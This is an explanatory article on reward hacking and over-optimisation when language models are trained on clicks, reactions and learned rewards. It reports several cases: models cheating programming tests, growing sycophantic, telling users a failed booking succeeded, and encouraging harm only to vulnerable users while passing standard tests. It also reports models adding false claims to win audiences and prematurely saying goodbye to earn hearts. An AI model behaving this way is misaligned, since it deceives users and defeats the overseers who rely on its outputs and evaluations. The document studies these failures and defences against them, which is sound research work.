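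Ratings that users volunteer are a poor measure of how useful a response is. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in live use, found that people often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over useful questions. The chatbots' developers use these models to help rank sampled answers, but not as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

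A live test measures what shoppers do with the results, including whether they buy a product and keep it. A trick that works only with the current ranker counts as a success, which is fair until the shop replaces that ranker. But an average can hide harm to a small group of queries, and a short test will miss harm that builds up slowly. Sellers whose products no longer appear at the top may lose sales even if total sales don't change.

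As a control, Li and colleagues repeated their training with random numbers as rewards. The number of top-ranked products stayed within 21 of its starting value in every setting, so extra training alone did not cause the loss of variety.

### Detecting exploitation during training

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to catch exploitation during training. Its experiments cover chatbots and programming, not rankers.

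The method first trains two models against a frozen reward model. The "Hacker" is a language model trained to earn high rewards without detection. The "Auditor" is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes just before its final score) to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

The Auditor's good examples are answers that people preferred and that pass a task-specific check. Its bad examples are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer and whose activations differ from a rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's do. The two models train in turn, so the Auditor's training data keeps gaining new exploits.

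The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary language model with the reward

R × A^γ

where R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's probability and γ sets the severity. Suppose two answers each have a reward of 0.9, and the Auditor gives them probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, their rewards become 0.71 and 0.04.

The Auditor's probabilities are averages over 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with high rewards. The reward model barely separated the two groups, with average scores of 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploitative ones. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

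Ordinary PPO made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model more sycophantic. The rate at which it abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and the model was almost as helpful as under ordinary PPO. In programming, the share of answers that cheated the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% under PPO. With the Auditor it rose to 18.4%, which is much lower but still nearly five times the rate before training.

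An Auditor also works best on the kind of exploit it was trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy could detect answers that were merely long, and those trained on length could detect sycophancy. Accuracy was close to chance when Auditors trained on either were tested on programming, or the other way round, so a shop would probably have to train its own Auditor.

The Auditor would also need access to the ranker's internal activations. BM25 has none, and an outside search engine doesn't expose them. The formula needs rewards that are never negative, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 raises it to −0.08, which rewards the suspicious text. Because the Auditor judges one output at a time, it would have no basis for flagging a shampoo that suits each shopper tolerably well, even if the recommender showed it to everyone.

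## What if the clicks are real but the text gets worse?

A reward model can correctly predict that shoppers will click on "winter coat clearance 80% off", even though they then find only thin coats. Predicting clicks more accurately would not fix this, and it may help the language model find misleading text sooner.

Suppose the click appeal of an advertisement is the sum of two independent qualities that vary equally: how well the text describes the parka and how much it exaggerates. The shop runs the highest-scoring of 100 texts. If the scores correlate at 0.22 with true click appeal, as estimated earlier for Meta's ad-writing reward model, the winner exaggerates by about 0.4 standard deviations more than the average text. If the scores predict click appeal perfectly, it exaggerates by about 1.8 standard deviations more. The description improves by the same amounts, so shoppers may still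 benefit overall. But if exaggeration harms them more than a better description helps them, using the perfect predictor does about four and a half times as much net harm as using the weak one.

### Names, numbers and "shocking"

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses language models to write phone notifications that invite people to watch a video. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that mentioning an idol's name or a specific number often makes people much more likely to click.

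That is useful information if the idol is in the video. But a language model trained on clicks could learn to add names and numbers that aren't in the video, and a ranker trained only on clicks isn't trained to penalise them. Bie and colleagues explored DPO, PPO and GRPO as ways to train their writer on their ranker's judgements, but held back all three because invented facts would be unacceptable in a notification. They state the effect of names on clicks as a fact, but say only that invented facts can occur, without counts or examples. Their warning draws on experience with these methods, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

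In the released system, the language model imitates successful past notifications in several styles, and the ranker picks one of the results. Click-through rates rose by 14.1% on the notifications the system replaced. The language model isn't trained on the ranker's choices, so training can't amplify the ranker's bias. But the ranker may well still pick a candidate that contains an invented name.

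*From What Works to Why It Works* describes a language model fine-tuned on headline A/B tests, in which a publisher shows different versions of a headline to randomly chosen readers. The share of the model's headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) presents the same line of research, which uses tests from the website Upworthy, and reports that ordinary DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common.

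These headlines may not even be good at attracting clicks. In one of Sudhir's examples, two headlines for the same article about the death penalty got 19 clicks from 3,017 views and 26 from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the 38% difference in click-through rate to the wording, but two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A word can also lose its effect through overuse, and the original tests can't show how readers would respond if nearly half of all headlines used the word "shocking". So some of the damage may come from wrong predictions about clicks.

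### Love reactions at Meta

Meta's work on its chatbot separates the two problems better, because the company tested the trained models on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* uses the heart-shaped "love" reaction, which users leave on about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply will receive a heart, using a million replies chosen so that 10% had one.

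To check the estimates, the researchers had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. The correlation between these averages and the change in love reactions that Meta had measured when it tried each version on users was 0.95. Meta hadn't trained any of the ten directly on the love score, so this result alone doesn't show that the predictions stay accurate when a chatbot is optimised for that score.

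The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using repeated best-of-four selection and a KL penalty. The versions differed only in the weight on the love score. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 on a safety reward model, both trained on annotators' judgements.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
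| Predicted love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, so the reward model somewhat overestimated the gains but got their direction and rough size right. In a test with a million prompts per version, a 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for that gain and 0.7% to 19% for the 9.7% gain. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the smaller gain could still be due to chance.

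Meanwhile, helpfulness fell. The researchers report losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. If the scores keep their usual scale, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical reply from the version without the love reward about 56% of the time. The safety losses were about the same at both weights. The researchers had noticed that the love score sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

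The most visible fault was that the model with the highest love weight learned to say goodbye before the user had finished the conversation. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When one user typed gibberish, the model said goodbye again and again. Both love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

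Yet the goodbyes explain very little of the gain in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the extra 2.1% of messages containing it would raise the total by only about 2%, leaving the other 26 points mostly unexplained. The researchers found that the model's tone had become more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A company can easily count and penalise goodbyes, but it is much harder to decide whether a more cheerful chatbot is better for someone who asks for relationship advice.

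### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more serious failure with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments made together, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these adjustments combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much, because OpenAI gives no experiment that isolates their effect.

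Even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up ratings would have favoured the update. Before the launch, OpenAI measured users' reactions directly by trying the model on a small number of them, and they seemed to like it. The offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called that the wrong decision.

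### Simulated users

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training method, KTO, resembles DPO but needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, rather than matched pairs. After each round, the new model talked to more simulated users and the researchers trained it again.

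In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give it a bad rating when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some rated the chatbot higher when it encouraged them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none.

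Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Averaging over all users would be a poor way to find such a fault, because 98% of the conversations look fine.

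The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

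We can't estimate from these experiments how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings. They also call one of their four settings unrealistic. The GPT-4o update later showed that a company can release a model that pleases users in ways that may harm them, and that its tests can miss the problem. OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable people.

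In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience's approval by having two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 characters, each with a different biography. Each character read two versions of a text, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the version most characters chose, and in some runs also trained it to predict the comments.

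Another language model, GPT-4o, checked 1,024 new texts per task for false claims and other harmful content. The table covers the runs that included the comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Texts with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
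| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the prompts included instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80.

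The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the trade-off look tidier than it was, because the two figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deception, and the run with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points in sales. The 14.0% rise was also small in absolute terms, from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence, because the number containing false claims rose from about 17 to 49.

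El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The trained models mostly won by larger margins, but false claims in election statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again.

In one comparison, real people read product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after the training that included comments. Asked which text would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in simulation carried over to people's stated preferences. But they weren't spending money, and they couldn't use the product to find out that a claim was false.

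The false claims can't have contributed much to these wins. Llama added them to only 0.3% more of its sales pitches, far too few to explain a 6-point gain. Even for Qwen's social media posts, if every additional false post went from an even chance of winning to a certain win, that would account for only 1.6 of the 7.5 points. A shop might be able to remove the false texts and keep most of the gain, if it can identify them.

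People also respond to these incentives. In an experiment, Serra-Garcia (2026) varied the incentives of freelance professional writers and found that rewarding them for attention could leave readers less informed and with more biased beliefs. Part of the harm came from what the writers left out, which a check for false statements would miss.

### Can extra objectives protect quality?

The usual remedy is to reward accuracy or safety as well as clicks. Most systems add the scores together with fixed weights, so a large enough gain on one can offset a loss on another. Suppose a truthful parka advertisement has a click score of 0.5 and an accuracy score of 1, while a false one scores 0.9 and 0.4. With equal weights, the truthful text scores 1.5 and the false one 1.3. If the shop doubles the weight on clicks, the false text scores higher, at 2.2 to 2.0. Adding another reward that usually agrees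 with the click score has the same effect, so accuracy can lose influence even if its weight stays the same.

The shop could instead set a minimum standard. If it rejects every text with an accuracy score below 0.9, the false advertisement loses however high its click score is. The Meta researchers suggest a similar rule for the goodbyes, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In their experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so a reply to one of the love prompts earned nothing directly for being helpful.

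Both designs depend on the accuracy score, which the language model can also exploit. In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jeong, Chow and colleagues trained models at Google to write film recommendations. They combined four rewards: factual accuracy, appeal, fit with the user's tastes, and relevance to the user's stated preferences. The accuracy reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the film's description supported the text.

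A fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning scored 0.54 for accuracy on that classifier's scale. Training on appeal alone lowered the score to 0.52, and training on the user's tastes alone lowered it to 0.47. With all four rewards, the score was 0.71, so the extra objective improved accuracy as intended, at least according to the classifier.

Human raters disagreed with the classifier. Of the four models trained on a single reward, the one trained on accuracy scored highest with the classifier (0.76), but people rated it lowest for accuracy (4.18). They rated the model trained on appeal highest (4.53). Jeong and colleagues suspect reward hacking and argue for using several rewards together. But the raters may have mistaken well-written text for accurate text, in which case the classifier was closer to the truth. The human ratings covered only the single-reward models, so they don't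 show whether combining the rewards solved the problem.

For headlines, an obvious extra objective is a penalty for clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) treats clickbait as the overuse of cues that are legitimate in moderation, so the right strength of the penalty is a matter of degree. *From What Works to Why It Works* found that penalising clickbait directly did not improve every measure of quality at once.

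Its own method gives the model written explanations of why headlines work, such as a gap in the reader's knowledge that the article fills. A language model proposes these explanations from pairs of tested headlines, and the researchers keep the ones that improve the generated text across the training data. People preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from ordinary fine-tuning 31.5%. Clickbait also fell, although nothing in the training penalised it.

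### Slower signals

A shop can also wait to see what people do after they click. Kuaishou already does this when it chooses past notifications for its language model to imitate. A notification qualifies only if fewer than 40% of viewers left the video quickly, more than half watched for a long time and under 1% gave negative feedback. Misleading text should often fail this test, though it can still pass if the video is good.

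Slower signals are usually rarer, so it takes more views to detect a change in them. If one view in a thousand leads to a purchase, detecting a 6.5% rise in purchases takes nearly four million views of each text, compared with 120,000 for a similar rise in clicks.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failed update, OpenAI blames too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI would measure that. One possible measure is whether users come back (retention), but the Meta researchers warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than love reactions are.

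One reason for choosing love reactions was their link with retention. New users whose share of love reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, after adjustment for how much they used the chatbot on the first day. People who already like the chatbot probably give more love reactions and also come back more, so this doesn't show that earning more love reactions brings users back. Even if it did, the 28% gain would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02% at that rate, because it raised the share of loved messages by just 0.028 percentage points.

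Retention can also reward the wrong things. Someone may return every day to a chatbot that flatters them, and their interests may change as they use it.

### What users know that annotators don't

Discarding clicks and reactions would still be a mistake. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines and judge answers to questions they didn't ask, while the person who asked knows what the answer was for. Meta's helpfulness score estimates what annotators prefer, so its fall doesn't prove that users were worse off. Some users may have been glad to see fewer replies ending in "How can I help you further?"

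Click data is also hard to replace with judgement. *LOLA* (2024) tested whether language models could pick the most-clicked Upworthy headline. Prompted models did poorly, and even a fine-tuned Llama model was only slightly better than chance. Noise in the click counts explains some of this, but the results suggest that a headline's wording is a weak guide to how many people will click. The paper's method combines a model's predictions with live results, showing the headlines that are doing well to more readers. In simulations on the Upworthy data, this earned more clicks than ordinary A/B testing.

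Users' reactions are least informative about things they can't check, such as whether a booking went through or what a watch case is made of. A user who believes a false answer may react with a heart and mean it. The Meta researchers found that their love score was a poor guide to whether a reply was true, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. A company could reasonably use such a score to choose between replies that have already passed a separate fact check.

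## Does retraining the reward model stop over-optimisation?

In the earlier example, the reward model overrated bare keyword lists because its training log contained none. Once the language model starts writing such lists, the shop can correct the mistake by showing people pairs of the model's latest advertisements, asking which is better, and refitting the reward model on their answers. The new reward model gives keyword lists a low score, and the shop trains the language model against it until another weakness appears. Researchers call this cycle *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

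Gao and colleagues used their 2022 law to predict how much the cycle would help. Under that law, one round of reinforcement learning that moves the policy a distance d from its starting point improves true quality by d(a − b ln d). If the shop covers the same distance in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, every round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). The total is

d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

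With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 8, the gain is about 1.3 for one round and 5.8 for four. A single round to a distance of 8 goes well past the peak in quality, while each of the four rounds stops at a distance of 2, where quality is still rising.

This calculation assumes that distances add up from round to round and that a and b stay constant, so each new reward model must be as reliable around the latest policy as the first was around the original. Even then, retraining would not reduce regressional error, because the extra term contains only b. If half of the reward is noise, half of each round's apparent gain will also be noise.

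The formula must also fail for large k, because the gain it predicts grows with ln k, which has no limit, while the total distance stays the same. Gao and colleagues measure quality in standard deviations. If quality is normally distributed, no policy at a distance of 8 can raise the average by more than 8√2, or about 11.3 standard deviations. The formula exceeds that limit at 23 rounds. Each round then covers a distance of only 0.35, and the single-round law is unreliable so close to the starting point.

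### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the cycle four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy and reward models came from the Pythia family of open models; the policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 general instructions, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on these choices. They then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps, using a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, which was low enough to allow considerable over-optimisation.

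They first compared three ways of using the accumulated data, restarting the policy from the original model each time. They trained the reward model on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 drawn equally from every round, or on all the comparisons so far, which totalled 4,000 by the fourth round.

Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 (square-root distances of about 7 to 14). In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero at divergences beyond 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive there under all three methods.

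Some of the benefit of pooling must come from having four times as much data. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so 1,000 is very few to start with. But the reward models that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, so fresh data helps even when the amount stays the same. A single round with 4,000 comparisons would show how much freshness adds to pooling, but the experiment did not include one.

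Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters into one model. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters was no better overall than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they did almost as well as pooling the data.

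Averaging the reward models' scores can inflate the result, because the older models were never trained on the newer policy's text and may overrate it. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but it also keeps any score that an older model set too low.

Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds of retraining under every design, and gains flattened after the third. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the learned and gold reward models, since an average can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring texts. The two distributions moved closer together early in each round, then diverged as the policy got further from its starting point.

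More rounds of retraining are not generally guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges on a stable reward model, one that would not change if the researchers optimised against it and retrained. The theorem applies only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's output, but PPO can turn a small change in the reward into a very different policy.

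### Why a damaged policy may not recover

Where the policy restarted in each round made a large difference. Returning to the original model every time was the most robust option, while continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Policies that continued this way over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

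Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's output. Suppose the shop's language model now writes keyword lists 99.9% of the time. A batch of 16 samples will contain an ordinary advertisement less than 2% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would rarely have one to reinforce. The KL penalty doesn't help, because training measures it from the policy at the start of the current round, so it pulls the policy back towards keyword lists.

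The new comparisons may also be uninformative. If the same policy writes both texts in a pair, only about two of 1,000 pairs will set a keyword list against an ordinary advertisement. The other 998 will train the reward model to rank keyword lists against each other. If the shop had stopped when the policy was writing lists half the time, about 500 pairs would have set a list against an ordinary advertisement. Collecting judgements early, or pairing each new text with one from the original model, should make retraining more effective.

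Restarting each round from the original model is safer because the policy loses its bad behaviour while the reward model keeps what it has learned. But the policy must also relearn its good behaviour, which limits how far it can improve. A compromise is to start each round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters at the start and end of the previous round. With this method, performance improved steadily over the four rounds, and more so with the larger reward model, but the method could not correct runs that had badly over-optimised.

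These results don't directly test the 2022 formula, which describes a policy that continues from where the previous round ended, with each round stopping after a short distance. Continuing from the previous policy was the worst option here, but Wolf and colleagues let every round run well into over-optimisation. A policy carried forward from an earlier checkpoint might have done much better.

### Fifteen generations of chatbots

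*CharacterFlywheel* describes a similar cycle at Meta on a far larger scale. Between January 2024 and September 2025, Meta developed 15 generations of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, annotators compared replies in new conversations, and Meta trained new reward models for the next version. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long trials, with gains of up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of engagement depth.

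To guard against exploitation, Meta filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count, so that the reward model would not learn to favour those features. It also used a model that scores one reply at a time for reinforcement learning, and added a model that compares two replies side by side for the final checks. A policy that had exploited only the first model would then do badly on the second, although models trained on similar comparisons can share mistakes.

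The improvement over so many versions shows that the cycle can keep working in a real product. How much of the gain came from retraining the reward models is unclear, because Meta had no parallel version with a frozen reward model. Meta also changed the training data and added image generation, which it credits with a significant increase in engagement.

### Can retraining reinforce the errors?

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeatedly retraining the reward model can make over-optimisation worse. The policy's output determines which texts the next reward model learns from. If the policy concentrates on bad texts that score well, the reward model may fit those texts at the expense of all others, and its new errors may again favour bad text.

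The usual training method ignores this effect because it treats the reward model as fixed during each policy update. Gauthier and colleagues derive the reward that a policy would maximise if training took the next reward model into account. This reward is the ordinary score plus a correction for how the text would change the reward model. In a simplified version, the correction is how much retraining on a text would change that text's score. It is negative for an overrated text and positive for an underrated one.

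Calculating this requires the text's true quality, so the researchers also propose an estimate based on the reward model's last two versions. In its simplest form, the corrected reward is

r_t + γ(r_t − r_{t−1})

where r_t is the current score, r_{t−1} is the previous version's score and γ sets the strength. Suppose retraining has just lowered a keyword list's score from 5 to 2, while an ordinary advertisement has stayed at 1.5. The list still has the higher score. With γ = 0.5, its corrected reward is 0.5, so the advertisement wins. The estimate assumes that a score that has just fallen still has further to fall.

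In a small simulation with a known best answer, ordinary iterated training approached that answer and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one helped considerably. The reward model also learned from only the 50 most recent examples, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that keeping more of the old data would have helped.

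The researchers then ran 500 rounds with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using another language model to supply the preferences. The trained policies answered 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and a separate model compared their answers. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the full correction won 63.2% of its comparisons with the ordinarily trained policy. But the full correction queried the model that supplied the preferences whenever it selected a text for training, so it used information that ordinary training did not.

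The estimated correction, which needs no such help, won 54.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The one-sided p-value is 0.029 and a two-sided test would give about 0.057, so this is weak evidence that the estimated correction works. The reported comparisons also leave out the original Llama model, so they don't show whether ordinary iterated training made that model worse or improved it less than the corrected training did.

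### Retraining without new judgements

Human judgements are expensive, so several groups have tried to update the reward model without collecting more. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. The weight of a pair is

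[π(y₁) / π₁(y₁)] × [π(y₂) / π₁(y₂)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the one that wrote the texts. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write each text, the pair counts 100 times as much. The reward model then concentrates its limited accuracy on the kinds of text that the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues report better results than ordinary PPO and DPO on summaries and chatbot answers.

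With unlimited data, the weights would produce the best possible reward model for the current policy, but with a normal amount, a few comparisons can carry most of the weight. Suppose the original model wrote a keyword list once in 1,000 texts and the current policy writes one half the time. Of 1,000 old comparisons, about two include a list, and those two would carry roughly two-thirds of the total weight. A wrong label on either could then ruin the reward model. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this risk but also weakens the correction.

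*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, SAVE, in which the reward model learns from its own scores. The model scores several new answers to a question and compares each score with the average it predicts for that question. Training then pushes high scores further above that average and low scores further below it. This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with the reward model also improved.

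SAVE can make a reward model more consistent, but it can't correct a confident mistake. If the reward model predicts an average score of 1 and gives a keyword list a 5, SAVE treats the list as a good example and trains the reward model to score it even higher.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tested similar self-training. They used the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest as preferred and rejected examples, and retrained only its final scoring layer. On chatbot questions, this raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 29.5% with a frozen reward model to 32.0%. On summaries, where the policy was a smaller Pythia model, the retraining lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%.

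Their own method, R2M, also gives the reward model the language model's internal activations as the language model writes. With R2M, the win rates rose to 35.6% and 81.0%. Huang and colleagues argue that the activations contain information about quality that the reward model can't get from the text alone. Replacing the activations with random noise removed the benefit, which fits this explanation. But the language model's activations now affect its own reward, which may give it a new way to exploit the reward model in longer training.

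### Updating both models at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses outside evidence to update the reward model at every step. The policy solves mathematics problems, and the reward model is given the correct answer when it scores each solution. After scoring a group of solutions, Cooper picks one that a simple rule-based checker accepts and has a language model alter it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the altered copy.

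In tests, 96% of the solutions the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions because it often failed to recognise answers in an unusual format. Cooper uses the checker only to find good examples, so rejecting many correct solutions does little harm.

| Reward | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
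| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The figures are average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems. With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy on one of those sets collapsed after about 120 steps, as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The reward model's own accuracy on a standard test was 89.4% before training and stayed at about 89.7% while Cooper updated it. The updates prevented the collapse without making the reward model noticeably better on ordinary solutions, so a test of that kind would not have revealed the difference between the frozen and updated reward models.

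Cooper beat the checker alone by only half a percentage point, so for mathematics most of the benefit comes from having a reliable checker. A shop's list of relevant products has similar strengths and weaknesses. Most listed products suit the query, but many suitable ones are missing. The shop could update its relevance model using the listed products as good examples, then use that model to score the unlisted ones. Hong and colleagues did not test this, and the shop would still need a reliable source of bad examples.

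### Judges and clicks

Retraining with outside judgements works in these experiments because the judge is fixed and labels whatever the researchers give it. Wolf and colleagues' gold model can compare any two answers, however strange, and applies the same standard in the fourth round as in the first. Meta's annotators are fairly close to such a judge, because the company can show them any pair of replies, although it changed some of the questions it asked them as new faults appeared.

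Logged clicks don't meet either condition. Shoppers can click only on products the search engine displays, so if the rewriter's queries never return overcoats, the latest log will contain no clicks on overcoats for retraining the reward model.

Shoppers' behaviour also changes between rounds, partly because of what the system has shown them. For example, a brand that appears on every page may attract more clicks as it becomes familiar. Gauthier and colleagues' estimated correction would then add a bonus for that brand because its score had risen since the last version, even if extra exposure caused the entire rise.

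## How does a loop retrained every week work in production?

TikTok retrained its query rewriter every week for more than five months, each time on a new week of users' clicks. The rewriter, CoRe (short for "context relevance"), handles searches that people make just after watching a video in their feed. It receives the query and the last video they watched. If someone watches a clip about down parkas and then types "how to wash", the rewriter might produce "how to wash a down parka at home".

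Wen and colleagues describe a weekly cycle with five steps:

1. The team takes a week of search logs and collects videos that people often clicked and videos that they often saw but ignored.
2. The current rewriter writes 30 versions of each query, none longer than 30 tokens.
3. The live search engine's relevance model scores each version against the videos.
4. The team turns the best and worst versions into preference pairs and trains the current rewriter on them in a single pass.
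5. An automated check, the *promotion gate*, compares the new rewriter with the current one on logs from the following week. If the new one passes, it goes live. Otherwise the current one stays, and the next cycle starts from it again.

### A reward built from ratios

The relevance model gives each pair of rewrite and video a score between 0 and 1. The reward uses three averages of these scores. S_pos covers the clicked videos and gives more weight to those with higher click rates. S_neg covers the ignored videos and gives more weight to those that people ignored most often. S_rand covers five videos drawn at random from the whole collection. The reward is

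S_pos^1.1 / S_neg × (S_pos / S_rand)^0.05

Here it is with invented scores.

| Search text | Clicked | Ignored | Random | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how to wash" (the user's own query) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| "how to wash a down parka at home" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.37 |
| "washing cleaning clothes coat care tips" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 1.14 |

The last rewrite matches the clicked videos best, but it matches the ignored ones almost as well, so it earns less than the second.

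The team chose ratios because the search engine multiplies relevance into each video's ranking score. A clicked video therefore overtakes an ignored one when its relevance is higher by a large enough factor. The ratio measures that factor, which the rewrite can change. The comparison with random videos represents the first stage of search, where most competing videos are irrelevant. It has little influence, since doubling that ratio raises the reward by only 3.5%, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether it helps.

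The exponent of 1.1 favours rewrites that match the clicked videos well over rewrites that only match the ignored ones badly. Lowering it to 1 reduced average relevance by 0.71%. However, the exponent of 1.1 makes the reward slightly exploitable, because wording that doubles every score raises the reward by 7%.

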